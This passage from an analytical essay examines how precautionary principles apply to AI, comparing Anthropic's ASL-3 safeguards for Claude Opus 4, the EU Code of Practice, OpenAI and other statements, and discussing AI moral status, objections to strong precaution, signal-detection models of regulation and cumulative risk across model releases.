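Anthropic had specific grounds for saying "could not rule out", which makes the phrase more informative than "non-zero". Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some test tasks related to these weapons. Some outside experts hired to probe it reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic added that such tests are difficult and take longer to interpret as a model nears the threshold. It had judged Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the threshold for ordinary safeguards, so the standard distinguished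 between the two models. Still, Anthropic didn't specify how large an improvement would have been enough.

The action is the most precise of the five. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous information. It offered rewards to people who found ways around them, and it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These measures don't cover the whole threat, because the classifiers at first dealt only with biological weapons and the security measures were mainly designed to stop attackers who don't work for governments. The company still released and sold the model, with these safeguards as its precaution.

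The command is harder to classify. Anthropic explains that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which makes the decision sound optional. Yet the same explanation says the stricter safeguards are required whenever the company has not determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold. Anthropic could not rule out the need for the safeguards, so its own rules seem to have required them. Either way, it reserved the right to remove them if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. The command and the narrow threat are the main limits on the decision's strength as a precaution.

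Of the five statements, only the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is part of a regulatory system. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter names the precautionary principle in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the reasons for the commitments. Signatories recognise that the principle has an important role, especially for systemic risks that they can't yet fully assess because scientific data are missing or poor. According to the recital, they should therefore consider trends in the adoption and development of models when they identify such risks.

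The Act defines systemic risks as large-scale harms to, for example, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so its threat dimension is broad. Its uncertainty dimension is defective in the same way as the Rio Declaration's because it sets no minimum level of evidence.

The action in the recital differs from all the others because it restricts nothing. It calls for companies to look further ahead when they search for dangers, which is the kind of precaution that Ahteensuu found missing from Sandin's clause. The recital fits the clause only if we count looking for threats as an action, and then its action limits its strength. The recital is the mildest part of the chapter. The chapter's commitments also require signatories to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they proceed, so a company that cites only the recital understates its precautionary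 duty.

### The five side by side

| Text | Threat | Uncertainty | Action | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Druzin and colleagues | Human extinction | "Non-zero" risk | Regulation, form left open | States must |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Harms from economic obsolescence to extinction | No minimum evidence of danger; consensus on safety ends the ban | Prohibition of development | An appeal to nobody in particular |
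| EU Code, recital | Systemic risks | Data too poor for a complete assessment | Consider trends when identifying risks | Signatories should |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Need for safeguards not ruled out | Classifiers, monitoring and security controls | Permitted or required by its own policy |
| OpenAI | Loss of human control | Harm "may" occur; a capability score replaces evidence | Limits not yet set | Developers should, by agreement |

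The texts can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, for the same reason that some of the invented rules about bans and labels couldn't. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for much more drastic action than Anthropic took, but it would not have applied to Claude Opus 4, which was nowhere near outperforming all humans at almost everything. Anthropic's safeguards did apply to that model, but they would do little about most of the harms that worry the Statement's signatories. A person could consistently support both or just one.

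The command column also doesn't show differences in who has to act, because Sandin's clause has no place for them. In 2025 Anthropic acted alone, under a policy that committed it to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company replaced that policy in February 2026, mainly because the overall risk depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. OpenAI likewise wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. This reasoning may be right, but if a duty depends on competitors agreeing to it, no company has to act until they agree.

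None of the five texts specifies how much evidence of the harm is enough to trigger the response. Sandin and colleagues found the same omission in the environmental formulations reviewed in 1999. The five texts also don't give a probability below which the harm would no longer count.

The lack of a minimum standard of evidence for harm matters less in the *Statement on Superintelligence* and the two company announcements, because all three rely on evidence of safety instead. Each restricts a certain class of AI systems, and the restriction ends or loosens when somebody shows that the systems are safe enough. Such a rule needs a good reason for singling out that class, since otherwise the same reasoning would restrict any product that nobody had proved safe. It also needs a clear test for ending the restriction, but "broad scientific consensus" and "sufficient safeguards" are about as vague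 as Rio's "full scientific certainty". Anthropic came closest to a usable test, because its evaluators could compare a model with a described capability. However, when Opus 4 went on sale, they had not yet been able to tell whether it had that capability.

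## Disputes about AI precaution that the four dimensions clarify

Two people can both urge caution about the same AI system and still recommend opposite policies. Sandin's if-clause helps to find the part of the claim they disagree about, which sometimes neither of them has specified.

### Moral status and the missing threat

A being has moral status if people should consider its interests for its own sake. Many philosophers think an AI would qualify if it could suffer, but nobody knows how to tell whether one can. Several conclude that it is safer to grant moral status to too many beings than to too few. John Danaher, for example, has argued that wrongly excluding a being does much more harm than wrongly including one, because we go on treating the excluded being cruelly.

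Kaczmarek (2026), in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, answers that wrongly including AI already does harm. She cites press reports about people whose delusions centred on a chatbot, including a man who tried to kill someone because he believed OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. She also worries that people will give chatbots time and care that they would otherwise give to their families. And if deleting or retraining a model wronged it, safety researchers might have to stop doing both. Suffering in AI, by contrast, is still hypothetical. In one survey she cites, AI researchers put the chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1%, but gave 25% for 2034.

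The advice to "err on the side of caution" leaves the threat dimension unspecified. Granting AI moral status guards against cruelty to machines, while withholding it guards against neglecting people and animals. Kaczmarek is therefore right that caution alone doesn't favour granting AI moral status.

It doesn't favour exclusion either. Kaczmarek accepts that ignoring a suffering AI could be much worse than pampering an insentient one, but she gives the risk of ignoring suffering lower priority because it is less likely. Suppose that over-attribution is certain to do some harm, and that a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to suffer. The expected harms are equal if ignoring its suffering would be a thousand times as bad, which isn't far-fetched for a model that holds millions of conversations.

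Her evidence is also only loosely related to the action in dispute. The deluded users weren't following a precautionary policy, and she concedes that some of these harms can occur without anyone granting AI moral status. A precaution could be as modest as making developers look for signs of distress in their models, which doesn't require anyone to believe that a chatbot is conscious. Her objections to treating chatbots as persons are strong, but they apply much less to modest measures like this one.

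Defenders of precaution usually argue that people should take relatively undemanding measures to protect a system once the probability that it is sentient, meaning capable of good or bad experiences, passes some threshold (McClelland 2026, *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*). The philosopher Jonathan Birch sets the threshold at a probability that it would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland objects that we may be unable to tell which side of the threshold a system is on. If the threshold is 1% and the best estimate runs from 0.1% to 10%, we can't tell whether the rule applies. He doubts that better tests will narrow the range much, because science has made so little progress in explaining why any physical process is accompanied by experience.

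A drafter could address part of this in the uncertainty dimension by specifying that precautions apply whenever the top of the range is above the threshold. That rule would cover many systems, which is tolerable only if the measures really are cheap, and experts would still argue about where the range ends. McClelland makes a similar objection to the stricter policy of never building AI whose consciousness is uncertain. Some experts are confident that current language models aren't conscious and others lack that confidence, so they disagree about which systems count as uncertain.

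McClelland suggests that researchers could instead ask whether an AI has "valenced" states, which would feel good or bad *if* the AI were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks see in monochrome, so we can rule this out even if we don't know whether they are conscious. An AI without valenced states can't suffer, so it needs no protection. McClelland recommends that developers avoid building AI that has valenced states.

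This makes the evidence easier to gather, but it calls for much more drastic action: not building the system, rather than taking easy protective measures. McClelland mentions research that found "functional emotions" in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other work in which language models traded points off against stipulated pain. He takes no position on whether these are valenced states. If they are, his policy would have ruled out models that companies already sell. He admits that the policy might sacrifice the benefits of advanced AI, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that progress requires valenced states.

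### Does strong precaution contradict itself?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". One of his examples was arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit of 50 parts per billion might lead to over 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year, and since richer people tend to be healthier, spending that much may cause deaths too.

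Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle is similar, and critics have built on both objections in arguing about research on AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. They argue that versions of the precautionary principle strong enough to restrict such research because of catastrophic scenarios give contradictory advice. Weaker versions avoid the contradiction but don't support restrictions. For example, a strong version forbids continuing AI research, because it might lead to a catastrophe, but it also forbids careful companies from stopping, because careless ones might then cause the catastrophe instead.

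The contradiction comes from the action and command dimensions together. If governments *must* prevent every possible catastrophe, they can have two duties that they can't both fulfill. If they only *may* act, the conflict disappears, but they also have no duty to restrict anything.

In 2002, Sandin and colleagues answered a related charge, that precaution leads people to take new risks. For example, if farmers in a poor country give up pesticides to protect the environment, their crops may fail and people may starve. The paper blames this on framing the decision too narrowly. Any decision rule, including choosing the option with the best expected outcome, can lead to bad decisions if the people using it ignore famine. Sandin and colleagues propose applying the precautionary principle to the measures it prescribes. They admit that the principle may lead decision-makers to focus on a single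 conspicuous threat.

This answers the charge about new risks well, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma. Someone who compares expected outcomes can add famine to the calculation and still get an answer, because the method weighs one harm against another. A strong precautionary principle involves no weighing, so applying it to its own measures produces a second prohibition alongside the first, which is the contradiction the critics describe.

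The evidence requirement they suggest in reply to the charge of absolutism answers the dilemma better. The dilemma depends on each version of the principle being either strong or weak overall, but a drafter can keep "must" and a restrictive action while raising the evidence requirement. Suppose tests give good reason to think a model would help novices make biological weapons, while the claim that withholding it would do comparable harm is only speculation. A rule requiring "scientifically supported strong suspicions" would then restrict the model without also forbidding the restriction.

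Where there is good evidence on both sides, the principle still needs a way to weigh harms. Kaczmarek quotes a 2005 definition from COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, that provides one. It calls for actions "proportional to the seriousness of the potential harm" and for considering the consequences of both action and inaction. This removes the contradiction, but it brings much of ordinary cost-benefit analysis into the action dimension. For AI research, the dilemma is therefore serious only where the evidence for the two dangers is about equally good or equally poor. That was a reasonable description of the field in 2005, when the catastrophic scenarios were almost entirely speculative.

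In a more formal version of the dispute, Martin Peterson, one of Sandin's co-authors in 2002, later argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule. Critics replied that his proof relies on restrictive assumptions, for example that a decision-maker can compare any two options, and so misses the most interesting cases. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the proof to cases where some options can't be compared, and the incoherence remains.

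### Choosing a measure

People often argue about whether AI needs a "weak" or a "strong" precautionary principle, and some add a "super-strong" grade. The Rio Declaration is the usual example of the weak grade, and the Wingspread Statement is the usual example of the strong grade. A 2002 formulation by the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder is one example of the super-strong grade.

| Dimension | Weak (Rio) | Strong (Wingspread) | Super-strong (Blackwelder) |
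|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Significant damage to health or the environment |
| Uncertainty | No full scientific certainty | Some causal links not established | Nature or likelihood of the damage uncertain |
| Action | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures | Stop the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur |
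| Command | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Measures "should" be taken | The principle "mandates" stopping |

Each step changes several dimensions, not always in the same direction. The super-strong version calls for far more drastic action than Wingspread, but its threat dimension is weaker because it covers only significant damage. The label "strong precaution" therefore doesn't show whether a critic who rejects it for AI objects to the low threshold of harm, the neglect of cost or the force of the command.

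Signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding when evidence justifies raising an alarm, is a more exact approach. In rough outline, a recent application to AI regulation has a regulator test a system and get a score. Harmful systems tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The *discriminability* of the test, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within each group. At d′ = 0 the groups overlap completely, so the score doesn't help the regulator tell harmful systems from harmless ones.

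The regulator chooses a cutoff and restricts every system that scores above it. A low cutoff catches more harmful systems but also restricts more harmless ones. The best cutoff depends on this ratio:

R = (probability of no harm × extra cost of wrongly restricting) ÷ (probability of harm × extra cost of wrongly permitting)

"Extra" means compared with the right decision in the same circumstances. In the red zone, R is very low and the best cutoff is so low that almost any test result would lead to restriction, so the regulator has no reason to wait for more tests of the same quality. In the green zone, R is very high and almost any result would lead to permission. In the amber zone between them, the result could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor. The amber zone narrows as the tests become less informative. At d′ = 0 it vanishes, and the regulator should restrict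 if R is below 1 and permit if it is above 1.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of being harmful, and the loss is 1,000 units if a regulator wrongly permits it and 5 if the regulator wrongly restricts it. If tests are uninformative, the expected loss is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 from restricting and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from permitting. R is 4.95/10, or about 0.5, so the regulator should restrict the system even though it is 99% likely to be harmless.

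Better tests change this. If d′ rises to 2 and the test scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the best cutoff catches about 91% of harmful systems and restricts only about 26% of harmless ones. The expected loss falls from 4.95 to about 2.2.

When tests are uninformative, the answer is also sensitive to the assumed losses. If the loss from wrongly restricting the system is 11 instead of 5, R rises to 10.89/10 and the regulator should permit the system. Two groups that both distrust the science and differ only modestly about the losses will therefore demand opposite policies, which may explain some of the polarisation over AI. More research can't settle such a dispute unless people trust it enough to treat it as informative.

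In the model, a regulator also can't decide whether precaution is justified before choosing a measure. With the same 1% chance of harm, a ban that costs 20 if unnecessary gives R = 19.8/10, so the regulator shouldn't impose it. A duty to report incidents might prevent only a tenth of the damage, but if it costs just 0.5 when unnecessary, R is 0.495/1 and the regulator should impose it. The threat and the evidence are the same in both cases. Sandin's clause puts the action after the trigger, but in the model the cost of the action helps determine whether the trigger is met. A regulator would still have to compare the total benefits and costs of the measures that pass.

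One limit of the model is that it treats the Rio Declaration's version of the principle as prescriptive when it is not. Another is that anyone who considers extinction infinitely bad gets R = 0 however unlikely extinction is, which brings back absolutism. The model also requires a list of what could go wrong and how bad each error would be. A regulator might manage that for an AI that reads X-rays, but hardly for a general-purpose AI with almost unlimited uses.

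These distinctions clarify an older case against precaution, *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. The paper defines the principle as requiring a technology's proponents to prove it harmless and governments to limit its use until they do, which is close to the super-strong version. ITIF preferred an "innovation principle", under which governments encourage new technologies by default and regulate only where the potential harm is more than minor and market forces, liability law and existing rules probably won't control it.

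Yet ITIF conceded that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because mistakes there can be catastrophic. So its real disagreement with advocates of AI precaution was about whether AI posed that kind of threat. ITIF dismissed Elon Musk's warnings about AI as "nonsense" and quoted a technology executive who compared building a murderous AI to accidentally building the space station from Legos. If the probability of catastrophe is that low, R is high and AI falls in the green zone.

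But ITIF supported this low probability mainly with expert opinion from 2019 and the observation that most innovations turn out well, which is weak evidence about an unusual one. Several policies on its list, such as banning self-driving cars to protect drivers' jobs, were unrelated to catastrophic risks, so objections to them didn't weaken the case for precaution about such risks. By 2023, in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, ITIF was advising on how to regulate AI, though it still warned that many proposals would harm innovation.

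### Sixty small risks

All these arguments treat the decision as a single choice about one system or policy. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh pointed out in 2025 that the precautionary principle may give different results for one AI release and for a series of them. Suppose regulators restrict any activity with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new model has a 0.1% chance of causing one. Every release is allowed when judged alone. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of sixty releases causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 5.8%. The cumulative risk passes 1% at the eleventh release, although that release is no more dangerous than the tenth.

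Stefánsson found a similar conflict between judging chemicals separately and together. In *Time for caution*, Vredenburgh builds on Thoma (2022) and focuses more on how decisions unfold over time. An AI release judged alone may offer large benefits at very little risk, so the principle may not even permit restricting it, yet the releases call for caution when judged as a series. Vredenburgh sees no neutral way to choose between the two scopes and expects politicians to choose the narrow one, given their record on climate change.

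The 5.8% figure assumes that the models fail independently. If all sixty would fail for the same reason or not at all, the combined risk could be as low as 0.1%. The severity of harm can also accumulate, even when no single release could cause a catastrophe. Vredenburgh compares this to banks that gradually reduce their cash reserves. Each reduction seems harmless because a bank in trouble can borrow from the others, until so many have low reserves that one shock can bring down the system. AI systems embedded in finance, government and the military might weaken those institutions in the same way.

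Sandin's threat dimension can partly handle risk that accumulates across developers, because a drafter can define the threat as "the combined risk from all advanced models released this decade". But the if-clause doesn't prompt the drafter to specify a period or whose releases count together. It also doesn't determine what the eleventh developer must do when ten others have used up the acceptable risk. The clause therefore needs a further part that specifies scope.

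Thoma argues that precautionary principles have to constrain an agent's decisions over time, which takes more structure than they usually have as worded. She also warns that even principles with this structure invite procrastination. If the threshold is vague, no single release seems to cross it. People also tend to ignore risks they have already survived. After thirty releases without a disaster, a regulator who looks only ahead sees a 3% risk from the next thirty, and can restart the count at every review. Sometimes that is reasonable, since a danger that has passed can't do more harm. But a model that is still in use, or that anyone can download, may remain dangerous long after its release.

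One way to specify the scope would be to cap the total risk from all releases. Regulators would need a probability of harm for each release, which nobody can estimate well, and some authority over all the companies whose releases count toward the cap. For harms that build up across institutions, Vredenburgh suggests learning from the stress tests that central banks use to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock. A similar test of a hospital system or power grid that relies on AI wouldn't require anyone to decide which release had made the risk unacceptable.
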